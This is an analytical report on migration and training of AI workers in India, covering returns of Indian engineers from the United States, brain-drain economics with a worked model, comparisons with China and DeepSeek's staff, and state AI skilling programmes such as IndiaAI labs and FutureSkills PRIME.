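LinkedIn and the consultancy BCG track wider groups of workers. Nearshore Americas' *H1B Impact* cites a Bloomberg report, based on LinkedIn data, that the number of Indian professionals moving home rose 40%, and links the rise to the $100,000 H-1B fee. But Deccan Herald dates the rise to the third quarter of 2025, and Trump announced the fee only eleven days before that quarter ended. Layoffs and earlier worries about visas are much better explanations.

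BCG's measure shows India gaining AI talent, while Zeki's shows India losing it, probably because the two count different people. A data engineer who comes home to manage a team at a global capability centre adds to a broad measure of AI workers, but appears in Zeki's data only with a public paper, dataset or model. So India can gain engineers and managers in the same year that it loses researchers.

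### Indian engineers going home

Most figures in the Indian press for returns from the United States come from one staffing firm, Xpheno. They cover technology professionals of all kinds. Das gives the totals up to early June 2026, and a 5 November 2026 article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran gives the latest.

| Period | Moved to the United States | Returned to India | India's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
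| 2024 | 17,600 | 9,800 | 7,800 |
| 2025 | 21,200 | 15,100 | 6,100 |
| 2026, as reported in early June | 9,100 | 7,300 | 1,800 |
| 2026, as reported in early November | 14,800 | 12,900 | 1,900 |

Neither article explains how Xpheno counts people, and as a recruitment company, Xpheno has a commercial interest in stories about a changing job market. The trend in returns is plausible because the LinkedIn data show a similar trend, but the exact totals are less reliable.

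Xpheno's figures show that the number of people leaving India for the United States rose by a fifth in 2025. The decline Das describes began only in 2026. India's net loss still shrank in 2025 because returns grew faster than departures.

Since June, about 5,700 people have left and 5,600 have returned. Xpheno's co-founder, Kamal Karanth, told Jagran that 2026 could be the first year in which more technology workers return from the United States than go there. That looks unlikely, because returns would have to exceed departures by more than 1,900 in the last weeks of the year. A net gain in 2027 is quite possible if departures keep falling.

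The pace of returns in the autumn is also unclear. Xpheno's total was 12,900 in early November, but it had already reached about 12,700 by September, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B woes* (2026). Returns may have nearly stopped in October, but more probably the November report used data that ended shortly after September.

Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Jagran that the change is a gradual rebalancing, not a reversal, and that people continue to move in both directions. Xpheno's numbers fit that description better than they fit headlines about the end of the American dream.

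#### How many are frontier researchers?

Nobody has published the share of these returnees who have worked on frontier models, but we can roughly estimate how many Indian graduates work in the frontier workforce. Martijn Rasser put that workforce at around ten thousand people worldwide. Indian graduates made up 11% of the researchers in the United States in MacroPolo's 2019 sample and 19% of the wider American AI workforce in Interface's 2025 data. If the same shares applied to Rasser's ten thousand, between 1,100 and 1,900 people would have an Indian first degree.

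Roughly 400,000 Indians work in the United States on H-1B visas, so 15,100 returns a year is equivalent to nearly 4% of that group. If frontier staff returned at the same rate, India would gain about 40 to 70 a year. The real number is probably lower, because frontier laboratories pay more than other employers and can afford better immigration lawyers. These inputs are all uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the estimate to reach the high hundreds.

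Forty experienced people could still make a real difference in a country with perhaps 200 leading AI researchers. Bhattacharya (2026) reports in *For Indians, Silicon Valley’s lure is fading with AI layoffs* that some of India's elite technology workers are now considering a return. Their contribution would depend on the work available when they arrive.

### Pay and work after returning

India's technology job market is weak. Das reports that open technology roles fell to 93,000 in June 2026, the lowest in 28 months and 17% fewer than a year earlier. Vacancies at IT services companies, traditionally the largest employers, were down 31%. In the 2000s Indian recruiters pursued returning emigrants with generous salaries, but ThePrint writes that they no longer do.

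Global capability centres are the main exception, with demand up by 31% in Das's figures. Business Today's *India’s GCC boom brings senior Indian executives back from the US* (2026) reports that mid- and senior-level professionals are returning from the United States to lead operations at these centres. A former Google engineer who runs a retailer's technology office in Bengaluru has a good job and will train many others, but is no longer learning how to build frontier models.

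*Indian workers returning from the US face lower salaries, fewer jobs* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a survey that found lower salaries and stronger competition for returnees. In March 2026, the professional network Blind asked 2,316 Indian professionals in the United States what pay cut they would accept to return, as reported by Sharma (2026). A third would not accept any cut, and 45% would accept a cut of up to half.

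Sharma sees these answers as a barrier to return. A more hopeful reading is that up to two-thirds of the respondents seem open to earning less, some of them much less. But Blind's users are not a random sample, and people often answer differently when they have a real offer. An anonymous IBM employee claimed on Blind that staff who moved to India would lose nearly 80% of their pay. IBM has not confirmed that figure, which is a far larger cut than most respondents said they would accept.

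Industry experts told CNA in *India's brain drain easing?* (2026) that gaps in pay, research funding and cutting-edge work could make it hard for India to keep the people who return. The research gap matters more for frontier talent than for other engineers, because someone who has trained very large models loses touch with the field within a year or two without access to similar computing, and a higher salary would not fix that.

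### Schemes to bring researchers back

India's main schemes for scientists abroad are older than the current visa disputes and cover all of science. The Ramanujan Fellowship, for Indian researchers under 40 working overseas, has offered a salary of ₹135,000 a month (about $19,000 a year at 85 rupees to the dollar) and a research grant of ₹700,000 a year (about $8,200) for five years. The full award costs the government around $136,000, a third more than a single H-1B fee under the American proposal.

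These terms can work for a mathematician or a theoretical computer scientist, who needs a salary, good students and time, but not for anyone who wants to train large models. A modern graphics processor rents for about $2 an hour, so the annual grant would pay for an eight-processor server for roughly three weeks. A returning researcher who wants to train large models would need computing power from elsewhere, such as a company or the national programme.

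Another scheme, VAJRA, pays overseas scientists to spend up to three months a year at an Indian institution as visiting faculty. This is a much smaller commitment because they can keep their jobs abroad. It may also be the more realistic approach for frontier AI, since visitors who still work with large models can bring current knowledge each year. But employers that guard their methods closely may not let staff take part, and three months is too short to supervise a doctorate.

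### Europe as another destination

Indians who give up on the United States can look to Europe instead of going home. In January 2026 the European Union and India agreed a framework for cooperation on the mobility of students, researchers and skilled workers, at the summit where they concluded a free trade deal. The framework includes an EU office in India that will advise people on legal routes to Europe, beginning with the technology sector.

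The framework does not create a European work visa. EU treaties let each member state decide how many workers to admit from outside the union, so an engineer from Pune who wants a job in Munich or Paris still applies under German or French rules. Better information will help people who already qualify, but it cannot shorten national visa queues or make companies hire them.

Jobs have probably mattered more than agreements so far. According to Interface's data, the Indian-trained share of the AI workforce rose by eight percentage points in Ireland between April 2024 and September 2025, before the framework existed, but by less than one point in the EU as a whole. Ireland is English-speaking and hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, advantages that a mobility framework cannot give to other member states.

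## When emigration drains a country and when it builds skills at home

Economists disagree about whether a country loses when its skilled people emigrate. Emigrants take away work that benefited others, but the chance to leave can encourage more people to study, and those who go can send back contacts, orders and know-how. India has experienced all of these effects. The chance to leave has probably given it more engineers, while the loss falls mainly on research. China also used to lose most of its leading AI researchers, but it now keeps most of the new ones, largely because they can train and find demanding work at home.

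### Emigration as a loss

In the 1960s, economists usually held that a few departures did no harm to those who stayed. They reasoned that engineers who earn exactly what they add to output take both away when they emigrate, leaving as much as before for everyone else. Bhagwati and Hamada (1973), in *The brain drain, international integration of markets for professionals and unemployment*, rejected the underlying assumption that wages adjust until everyone has a job. In their model, wages are rigid and some graduates have no work. Emigration can then do further harm through an "emulation effect", in which professionals at home compare themselves with colleagues abroad and win higher salaries, so employers hire fewer of them.

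Hamada and Bhagwati (1975), in *Domestic Distortions, Imperfect Information and the Brain Drain*, judged the harm from emigration by the average income of those left behind, which falls if a departure reduces output by more than the emigrant's pay. The result depends on the profession. If some graduates hold jobs that need no degree, a graduate who leaves frees a job for an unemployed worker, and those left behind gain. If doctors are slowly moving from crowded cities to villages, emigration from the cities delays that movement, so villages suffer even if no village doctor goes abroad.

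Their last case fits AI research best. Domestic employers cannot tell exceptional graduates from ordinary ones, so they pay them all the same, while foreign employers can pick out the best. Suppose one engineer in ten produces 3 units of output, the others produce 1, and all of them earn the average, 1.2. When an exceptional engineer emigrates, the country loses 3 units of output and saves 1.2 in pay, so everyone else is 1.8 units worse off. They are 0.2 units better off when an ordinary engineer leaves, because the country loses only 1 unit and still saves 1.2.

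Indian employers can read the same research papers as Google, so they can identify exceptional people better than the 1975 model assumes. But the loss is the same if they still pay those people less than their work is worth to the country.

Governments also lose what they spent on the emigrants' education. To remedy this, Bhagwati proposed taxing the income of skilled emigrants. Schiff (2026) treats this tax and education subsidies as complements, since a higher tax could offset an overgenerous subsidy. But a country of origin would struggle to collect the tax without help from the countries where its emigrants live.

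### The chance to leave as a reason to study

Those early models took the number of trained people as fixed, or assumed that any extra ones would leave. Docquier and Rapoport (2012), in *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development*, review a later literature that drops this assumption. If a degree brings a chance of a foreign salary, more people will want a degree, and some of them will stay. A country gains only if pay abroad is high enough to attract students who can afford to study, and the chance of leaving is low enough that most graduates remain.

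The main test of this theory compared 127 developing countries. A 10% rise in the emigration rate of graduates was associated with a rise of about 0.5% over ten years, and about 2.3% in the long run, in the share of people who get a higher education. The comparison used past emigration as a proxy for students' expectations, and countries differ in many other ways that affect education. A later study followed the same countries from 1975 to 2000 and found similar effects, which makes the result more convincing.

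Fiji provides a sharper test of whether the prospect of emigrating builds skills at home. After a military coup in 1987, many skilled Fijians of Indian descent emigrated. Those who stayed behind invested heavily in higher education, partly to qualify under Australia's points system for immigrants, and overtook comparable ethnic Fijians in education. They may also have wanted qualifications as insurance against discrimination at home, so the hope of leaving may not explain the whole increase. In Tonga and Papua New Guinea, 85% of the very best school students had considered emigrating, which led them to take extra classes and favour subjects such as science.

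Simulations based on the 127-country study subtract the people who leave from the extra people who study because they might emigrate. Countries that gained typically had a highly educated share below 5% and lost fewer than 20% of their graduates. India, China, Brazil and Indonesia made modest gains, while many small and medium-sized countries in Africa and Central America had significant losses. In 2000, 4.3% of India's graduates lived in OECD countries, compared with 38.5% of Kenya's and 44.7% of Ghana's. Those rates include people who emigrated as children, so they overstate the share of graduates who left after earning a degree at home.

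### A worked model

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Let *p* be a trained person's chance of emigrating, *s₀* the share of a cohort that would train if nobody could leave, and *b* the strength of the incentive. The share that trains is then *s* = *s₀* + *bp*, and the share that trains and stays is *s*(1 − *p*). With *s₀* = 5% and *b* = 0.2, the results are:

| Chance of emigrating | Share that trains | Share that trains and stays |
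|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.375 | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.75 | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 21.0% | 4.2% |

The number of trained people who stay is highest at *p* = (*b* − *s₀*)/(2*b*), which is 0.375 here, and falls back to its starting level at *p* = 1 − *s₀*/*b*, or 0.75. If *b* is smaller than *s₀*, any emigration reduces this number.

The straight-line formula overstates the benefit of emigration at high rates, because the incentive to train never weakens in it. If the trained share instead responds to emigration at the long-run rate found in the 127 countries (an elasticity of 0.226), the number of trained people who stay peaks when about 18% leave, close to the 20% threshold in the simulations.

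The effect also changes over time. At *p* = 0.1, the long-run estimate corresponds to a *b* of about 0.15, which leaves 5.8% of the cohort trained and at home. The ten-year estimate corresponds to a *b* of about 0.03, which leaves 4.8%. A country could therefore have fewer trained people at home for a decade before it has more.

#### More engineers, fewer leading researchers

A country can gain engineers and lose its best researchers because the two groups leave at very different rates. India lost about 4% of its graduates in 2000, but four-fifths of the Indian-educated authors in MacroPolo's 2022 conference sample worked abroad.

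Without emigration, a hypothetical cohort of 100,000 people would produce 5,000 engineers and 50 leading researchers. If the prospect of emigrating raises the number who train as engineers to 7,000 and a tenth of them leave, 6,300 remain. If four-fifths of the researchers leave and the number who train rises in proportion to that higher share, 210 train but 42 remain.

The incentive is probably weaker for researchers, because a university can add places on a programming course much faster than it can find people to supervise doctorates. If the shortage of supervisors limits the number of new researchers to 100, only 20 remain. The country then has 25% more trained people in total but 60% fewer leading researchers. It will probably also be able to train fewer researchers in future, since some of those who left would have become supervisors.

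#### Visa limits and software

Students may also overestimate their chance of leaving. If they think it is 0.3 but a visa quota holds it at 0.1, 11% of the cohort trains and 9.9% trains and stays, almost twice as many as without emigration. The H-1B visa may have helped India's software industry in this way, because it rewarded computing skills while its annual cap stopped many skilled workers from leaving.

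This benefit is limited because students adjust once they see how few applicants succeed, and some will have prepared for jobs that hardly exist in their own country. Docquier and Rapoport give the example of doctors who study geriatrics for foreign patients when their own country needs paediatricians. Software skills were easier to use in India because companies there could sell the work to foreign customers.

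### Circulation of people and knowledge

Emigrants can also help their home country without moving back for good. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies at the University of California, Berkeley, described how this worked in computing. In the 1960s and 1970s, a few large corporations made nearly every part of a computer themselves. As specialist firms took over separate parts, a small company in Asia could supply one component if it knew what customers in California wanted. Saxenian (2001) argues that immigrant engineers were well placed to connect these suppliers with customers because they knew both languages and business cultures, and much that nobody had written down.

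Taiwan is her strongest case. Miin Wu earned a doctorate at Stanford in 1976 and stayed in the United States because Taiwan had no work that used his skills. He returned in the late 1980s, founded the chip company Macronix and brought 30 senior engineers from Silicon Valley. By 1999, engineers educated in the United States had founded 110 of the 284 companies in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park. The government had helped make this possible by acquiring chip technology, expanding engineering education and offering returnees good housing. Engineers came back in large numbers only after Taiwan had jobs for them, so their return was partly a result of growth as well as a cause of it.

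In India, emigrants helped more by sending work than by returning. Senior Indian engineers at American corporations were among the first to outsource software to India, which gave firms in Bengaluru a reputation with foreign customers. But Saxenian found little sign that emigrants were going back to start companies. Because her evidence consists of case histories, she cannot separate the emigrants' influence from the effect of low wages or widespread English.

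Frontier AI offers fewer openings of this kind. A chip designer could return to Taiwan and sell one component to many customers, whereas a few companies build the leading AI models largely in-house and guard their methods. An Indian researcher at one of these companies can recommend a Bengaluru supplier of data or software, but can't easily outsource part of a training run to it.

### What happened to Indian researchers who moved

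The best recent evidence on Indian scientists covers every field, not only AI. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs careers from the addresses on papers in OpenAlex. It includes people with 10 to 200 publications and counts a move when a new institution appears on two papers in a row.

Of 97,308 researchers who began publishing in India, 27,045 (27.8%) later moved abroad, typically seven years after their first paper. Of those, 73% had no recorded return, which is an upper limit on permanent emigration because some had left recently and may still come back. Many of the movers came from India's leading public institutions, including the Indian Institute of Science and the Indian Institutes of Technology.

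About a fifth of those who started in India therefore left without a recorded return, while four-fifths of the top AI authors worked abroad. Part of the difference comes from the method, which counts a student who leaves Chennai after a bachelor's degree and first publishes at Stanford as having started abroad. The main comparison excludes such people. This route is common among AI researchers, so the figures probably understate the loss in AI.

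Siraj and colleagues grouped researchers by their citation rates at the age when researchers usually emigrate, then compared those who moved with those who stayed. Movers went on to receive 7% to 32% more citations per paper, with the largest difference among those who had started with few citations, but they did not consistently publish more papers. The comparison cannot prove that moving caused the extra citations, because foreign universities may choose people whose careers are already improving.

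Returnees also kept their foreign contacts. The share of their co-authors who were outside India remained 32 to 40 percentage points higher than for people who never left. Those who settled abroad still had 11% to 17% of their co-authors in India, but it is doubtful that these links to India make up for the loss. Earlier research on inventors, which Siraj and colleagues review, found that emigration reduced access to knowledge in India on average, although links with emigrants were especially valuable for the country's most cited inventions.

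### How China came to keep its AI researchers

China once had the same problem. MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese researchers with papers at NeurIPS over the previous decade worked outside China, most of them in the United States. According to *Brain Drain to Brain Circulation*, the share of Chinese science and engineering doctoral graduates still in the United States five years after graduating fell from 98% in 2001 to 85% in 2011. India's share fell from 89% to 82% over the same period.

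They have since diverged. City AM reports that nearly 70% of the NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, and that about three-fifths had continued their studies there.

This change came mainly from younger researchers who never settled abroad. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 Chinese researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere, according to the business news site KrASIA. Few returned even though China had a strong AI industry and generous funding, and suspicion of Chinese scientists was growing in Washington.

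Interface puts more weight on returns. It links the China Initiative, a US campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, to a 75% increase in departures of scientists of Chinese descent. Both accounts can be true, because a large percentage increase from a low base still leaves most people where they were. But returns on that scale could not alone have doubled the share who work in China.

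#### DeepSeek's staff

More detailed data are available on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 reasoning model unsettled stock markets in January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex to trace the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston's 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, added two more papers.

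| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Whole career at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |

More than half of DeepSeek's traceable authors had never studied or worked outside China, so the country can evidently train people for frontier work without sending them abroad. Of the 49 authors in the first study with American experience, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its many institutes had links to 53 authors, more than any university.

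Foreign experience still seems to matter among top researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, a smaller share than among all authors. The 80 authors with American affiliations were also the most cited group.

The update reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure is not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general, because anyone who joined a Chinese company was likely to be in China. Carnegie's group of 100 is a much better guide to that rate, since it began with people in the United States and included those who stayed.

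OpenAlex has probably also confused some authors with namesakes. The current employers listed in the first study include a children's hospital in Boston and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely to employ people who train language models. Such mistakes would give people foreign careers they never had, so the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers may be higher than 54%. They would also inflate citation counts.

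### Which of China's conditions other countries share

Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary, describes China's approach in Business Standard's *Bringing India's best and brightest home* (2026). After 1978, China rebuilt its universities and sent many students abroad, at first accepting that large numbers would stay there. It later created research centres with modern laboratories and attractive salaries. Some invited foreign scientists to run laboratories at Chinese expense, on condition that young Chinese researchers worked with them. His opinion column does not test which policy mattered most, but the order of events resembles Taiwan's.

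India has excellent students and strong public institutes, but fewer places where those students can continue. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, plans to train 500 doctoral candidates, according to Interface. Saran adds that staff at some Indian institutions feel threatened by accomplished emigrants and don't welcome them. If he is right, more money alone would not bring those emigrants into Indian laboratories.

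Pay is a large obstacle to keeping the workforce as a whole at home. The government of Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, tells investors that the median salary for a software professional there is $12,000, compared with $131,450 in the United States. This elevenfold gap attracts foreign employers to Bengaluru but also gives its engineers a strong reason to leave. Closing the gap for leading researchers would cost less because there are so few of them. Paying 200 people $200,000 each would cost $40 million a year.

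Computing costs far more. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on the final training run for its V3 model, but Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the full computing cost closer to $500 million. China's developers could spend on that scale despite American restrictions on the chips they may buy, but few organisations in other lower-income countries could.

Brazil and Indonesia share India's low rate of graduate emigration, so they too could gain engineers from the hope of jobs abroad. Kenya and Ghana are in a harder position because they have lost a much larger share of their graduates and, with smaller populations, have fewer people who could become the first supervisors.

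## How Indian states train AI engineers beyond the main tech cities

Indian governments now offer AI training in small cities in some of the country's poorest states, but most of it consists of short introductory courses. Support for research is scarcer and less evenly spread. By July 2026 the national government had awarded only 686 AI fellowships, nearly a quarter of them to students from one state, Tamil Nadu.

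### Who pays for what

The union government funds laboratories, fellowships and courses through the IndiaAI Mission. The mission's training arm, FutureSkills, has ₹882.94 crore (about $104 million) over five years, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). That is 8.5% of the mission's budget, compared with 44% for computing. The electronics and IT ministry also backs a separate programme, FutureSkills PRIME, which it runs with the software industry association NASSCOM.

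State governments nominate vocational colleges to house the laboratories, and many also set up their own missions and institutes and provide land and incentives. In Uttar Pradesh, the state's IT department administers the IndiaAI Mission, and UPDESCO, a state company, carries it out, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the union government's press office.

ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports what a minister told parliament on 29 July 2026 about the national effort's progress. The table also includes the 27 laboratories that the government had already opened with NIELIT, its training institute for electronics and IT.

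| Part of the programme | Number | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI centres of excellence | 58 | Approved |
| Data and AI labs in vocational colleges | 543 | Approved |
| Data and AI labs at NIELIT centres | 27 | Established |
| Fellowships | 686 | Awarded, at 178 institutions |

The IndiaAI Mission pays for the "centres of excellence" from its startup budget. Free Press Journal's *IndiaAI Mission Gives Gujarat Massive AI Boost* reports that the two in Gujarat will support startups, small businesses and academic institutions. The centres may employ some researchers, but training researchers does not seem to be their main purpose.

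Approval is also weak evidence that a centre or lab will open soon, because the mission has been slow to spend. By March 2026, it had used about ₹257 crore of the ₹800 crore set aside for the 2025–26 financial year (Business Standard, 2026). The finance ministry halved the next year's allocation to ₹1,000 crore in response.

### What students learn in a small-city lab

The NIELIT labs offer four courses, according to IndiaAI. Two teach data annotation and data curation in Python (120 hours each). Annotators label examples for a model to learn from, for instance by marking diseased leaves in photographs of a crop. Curators collect, clean and organise the data. The other two courses are introductions to AI technology (90 hours) and to data science and analytics (120 hours).

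In Kurukshetra, a city in Haryana, the courses are free and last about seven weeks, according to NIELIT Kurukshetra's *IndiaAI Project*. A 120-hour course takes about 18 hours a week, a serious commitment for someone who also has a job or college classes.

All four courses are at level 3.5 of India's national qualifications framework, where the end of secondary school is level 4 and a doctorate is level 8. Students who finish one have learned some programming and can prepare data under supervision, which may be enough for a junior job. They have not learned how to design a model or run an experiment. Graduates of these courses who have no technical degree still count as tier 0, or AI-literate staff.

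The 27 labs are supposed to train 10,800 people in three years, according to NIELIT's *India AI Labs*, or 400 each if they share the target equally. The total budget is ₹14.62 crore, or about ₹13,500 ($160) per trainee. This would be cheap even if only half of the trainees used what they learned, which would bring the cost to about ₹27,000 ($320) for each person who did.

The lab at NIELIT Gorakhpur, in eastern Uttar Pradesh, reports 85 course completions and another 25 people in training. Just over half of these 110 places were in annotation or curation. The count is undated but probably from 2026. If the project's three years began when the ministry approved it in October 2024, the lab was behind schedule, because it had filled only 28% of its places after at least 40% of the time. A late start could explain this, and the lab may not be typical of the other 26.

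The vocational colleges will extend the same model. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities* reported in July 2025 that each lab would receive ₹6.9 million (about $81,000) over three years. At that rate, all 570 labs would cost about ₹393 crore, a little under half of the FutureSkills budget. If each lab trained 400 people over the three years, the labs would issue 228,000 certificates.

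### Certificates and targets in three southern states

#### Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh reports the highest figures of any state for AI and big data training under FutureSkills PRIME. Over three years, the programme enrolled or trained 153,783 people there, and 108,895 of them (71%) completed a course or gained a certificate, according to Prokerala's *Andhra Pradesh tops among states in AI, BDA skilling under FutureSkills PRIME* (2026). That completion rate is high for a mass programme. The figures come from a state government press release that cites the union ministry.

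The same release puts enrolment in AI and big data at more than 213,000, perhaps because that figure covers a longer period. Across all subjects, Andhra Pradesh accounts for about 19% of the programme's 2.3 million enrolments, although it had only about 4% of India's population at the last completed census, in 2011. Demand alone seems unlikely to explain this, because the state government promotes technology training heavily and colleges can enrol whole classes at once.

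The number of certificates is more than twice Zeki's count of AI authors and inventors in all of India, so most certificate holders must have no public research, dataset or model. What they learned may still make them better at their jobs, but these totals don't show how many can train a model.

Andhra Pradesh has also nominated nine vocational colleges for IndiaAI labs. One is in Visakhapatnam, which the state wants to turn into an AI hub, but others are in much smaller places, such as Dhone and Eluru.

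#### Telangana

Telangana has a target of 250,000 AI engineers, which is more than all the AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in the United States. The state had about 35 million people in 2011, so it could meet the target only by defining "engineer" broadly enough to include software staff who have learned to use AI tools and perhaps people with a short certificate. A narrower target, such as the number of people who have trained and evaluated their own model, would better measure the state's progress.

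#### Karnataka

Most of Karnataka's new institutions will be in Bengaluru, which is already a hub. In July 2026 the chief minister, DK Shivakumar, announced that the state would open India's first government-sponsored AI university in the city, according to Hindustan Times' *Karnataka to set up 1st govt-driven AI varsity* (2026). Later that month he said he wanted to take AI education to rural students and asked companies to invest in rural schools, according to ANI's *Karnataka Plans AI University, Rural Education Push* (2026).

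According to Upadhyaya (2026) in the newspaper Kannada Prabha, the state said in August that it aimed to train about 200,000 people before the university opens, and asked the American AI developer Anthropic to help. On 17 November the state announced specialised AI training for 63,200 engineering students, diploma students and professionals. It is unclear whether these places count towards the 200,000, and it is too early for results.

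Nipuna Karnataka, an existing state scheme, gives some idea of how actual training compares with such targets. One of its providers, FUEL SkillTech University, had reached 568 students by November, according to India Education Diary's *FUEL SkillTech University Strengthens Future Skills Training Across Karnataka* (2026). The scheme's total is higher because other providers also take part, but filling 63,200 places would take more than a hundred providers of that size.

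Karnataka announced six technology initiatives on the same day in November, and at least four are in Bengaluru, according to Coastal Digest's *Karnataka unveils six technology initiatives, plans AI training for 63,200 students* (2026). They include an AI Hub at the International Institute of Information Technology, as a first step towards the university, and a nine-acre robotics and AI zone developed with the Indian Institute of Science. It makes sense to put research facilities in Bengaluru because the city already has the professors and companies that students need, but a student in northern Karnataka will have to move there to use them.

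### Tamil Nadu's small mission and many fellowships

Tamil Nadu started its own AI mission in 2024 with a two-year budget of ₹13.93 crore, or about $1.6 million (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2024). The money had to cover training, startups, computing and the use of AI in government. It was enough to run pilots and coordinate other people's work, but not to pay for much research.

Outlook Business' *Free laptops to AI training* reports that a new state government's first budget, presented in August 2026, set aside ₹2,000 crore for laptops for college students. This is more than 140 times the AI mission's two-year budget. The laptops are not AI training, but students who share a phone at home cannot easily learn to program, so the scheme may help students in small towns more than a new institute in Chennai would.

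Later that month the state announced a ₹50 crore fund for startups, researchers, innovators and scholars, according to Angel One's *Tamil Nadu Government Bets Big on Deep-Tech and AI* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *TN Ramps Up AI Drive With New Pacts* (2026) reports that the state has also signed training agreements with companies and proposed an AI university and an "AI city". Arul's *TN Pushes AI, Digital Governance And High-Speed Connectivity* (2026) describes plans to widen the AI mission and build IT infrastructure outside Chennai. The previous government's plans focused more on the capital. They included a new 2,000-acre city near Chennai with technology parks and research centres, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Tamil Nadu Budget Analysis 2025-26*.

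Tamil Nadu's students won their 162 national fellowships before August, so none of these plans can be the cause. The state's many engineering colleges are a more likely reason.

### Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Odisha

Uttar Pradesh is India's most populous state, and its income per person is less than a third of Karnataka's. It plans 65 IndiaAI labs, but only the two at the NIELIT centres in Lucknow and Gorakhpur were operating in January 2026. By July 2025 it had put forward 49 vocational colleges, more than any other state. It plans one lab for every 3.1 million people, compared with one for every 4 million in richer Tamil Nadu, so the distribution of labs does not simply favour rich states.

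Bihar is poorer still, but three of the first 27 labs are there, in Patna, Muzaffarpur and Buxar. If each trains 400 people, they will reach 1,200 in three years, in a state with more than 100 million inhabitants. Odisha has one of the labs, in its capital, Bhubaneswar.

A broader project offers free courses in IT and electronics to 50,040 unemployed young people in Odisha, Jharkhand, West Bengal and Bihar over three years. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology describes it in a 2026 report on the ministry's spending. Each state gets 12,510 places, and 70% are reserved for members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have long faced discrimination. Few AI schemes reserve places for poor or excluded students so explicitly, but this project covers general computing skills and may include little AI.

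The project offers the same number of places in each state, so less populous states get more per person. Odisha has about 30 places per 100,000 people and Bihar has 12. Andhra Pradesh has already recorded about 220 AI and big data certificates per 100,000 people. The courses differ, so the comparison is rough, but Bihar would remain far behind Andhra Pradesh even if it filled every place.

### How far training reaches beyond the hubs

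The locations of the first 27 labs are the best evidence that basic training has moved beyond the main tech cities. Ten are in the north-eastern states, including labs in Kohima, Nagaland, and Aizawl, Mizoram. None is in Karnataka, Telangana or Tamil Nadu. Students in Kohima, who once had to travel to another state or study online, can now take a course in person.

FutureSkills PRIME reports that 86% of its candidates come from what officials call tier-2 and tier-3 cities, which usually means anywhere outside the eight largest metropolitan areas. (These tiers are unrelated to Interface's tiers of AI worker.) That is lower than the share of all Indians who lived outside those eight areas in 2011, about 93%, but higher than the share of urban Indians who did, about 77%. People in the eight largest areas are therefore still about twice as likely to take part as the average Indian.

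The ministry's target for smaller cities is also oddly low. Its wider skills scheme, which includes FutureSkills PRIME, aims to reach 15 million learners by 2030, 25% of them from smaller cities. FutureSkills PRIME already reports more than three times that share, so the target gives officials no reason to expand further beyond the big cities. A target for rural districts or the poorest states would be more demanding.

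#### Who gets the fellowships

Tamil Nadu received 24% of the fellowships but had 6% of India's population in 2011. Its average income is higher than India's, but so is Gujarat's, and Gujarat received far fewer fellowships.

| | Tamil Nadu | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of India's population, 2011 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Undergraduate fellowships | 96 | 4 |
| Postgraduate fellowships | 34 | 12 |
| PhD fellowships | 32 | 7 |
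| Share of all 686 fellowships | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Labs approved in vocational colleges | 18 | 37 |

Income therefore cannot be the main explanation. The gap between the two states is 24-fold for undergraduates but less than fivefold for PhD students. This suggests some colleges in Tamil Nadu encourage large numbers of undergraduates to apply, while many elsewhere do not. If so, the government could spread undergraduate awards more widely at little cost by advertising them better and helping colleges with applications. Doctoral awards would be harder to spread because they depend on where qualified supervisors work.

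General skills training does not show the same imbalance. Figures given to the Parliament of India show that Tamil Nadu accounted for 5.6% of the people trained or given an orientation between 2015 and June 2024 under PMKVY, the government's main short-course scheme, which is close to the state's share of the population. Programmes that depend more on existing universities seem to favour places that already have them.

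The rules for doctoral fellowships add to this concentration. The ministry asked the 50 highest-ranked research institutes to take on the new PhD students, according to a December answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. This should give students better supervision, and some of the leading institutes, such as the Indian Institutes of Technology at Kharagpur and Roorkee, are outside the largest cities. But a typical state university in Bihar gains no doctoral students from the rule who could later become lecturers.

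### From enrolment to research

People who run mass programmes often describe them as the start of a path to advanced work. The figures can be used to check the first two steps of that path.

| Step | What the figures show |
|---|---|
| Enrolment | 2.3 million in FutureSkills PRIME, all subjects; 153,783 in AI and big data in Andhra Pradesh |
| Certificate or completion | 1.3 million in all subjects (57%); 108,895 in Andhra Pradesh (71%) |
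| Relevant job | Not included in the reported totals |
| Postgraduate research | Not reported for certificate holders |
| Tier 2 work as an AI researcher or engineer | Not reported for certificate holders |

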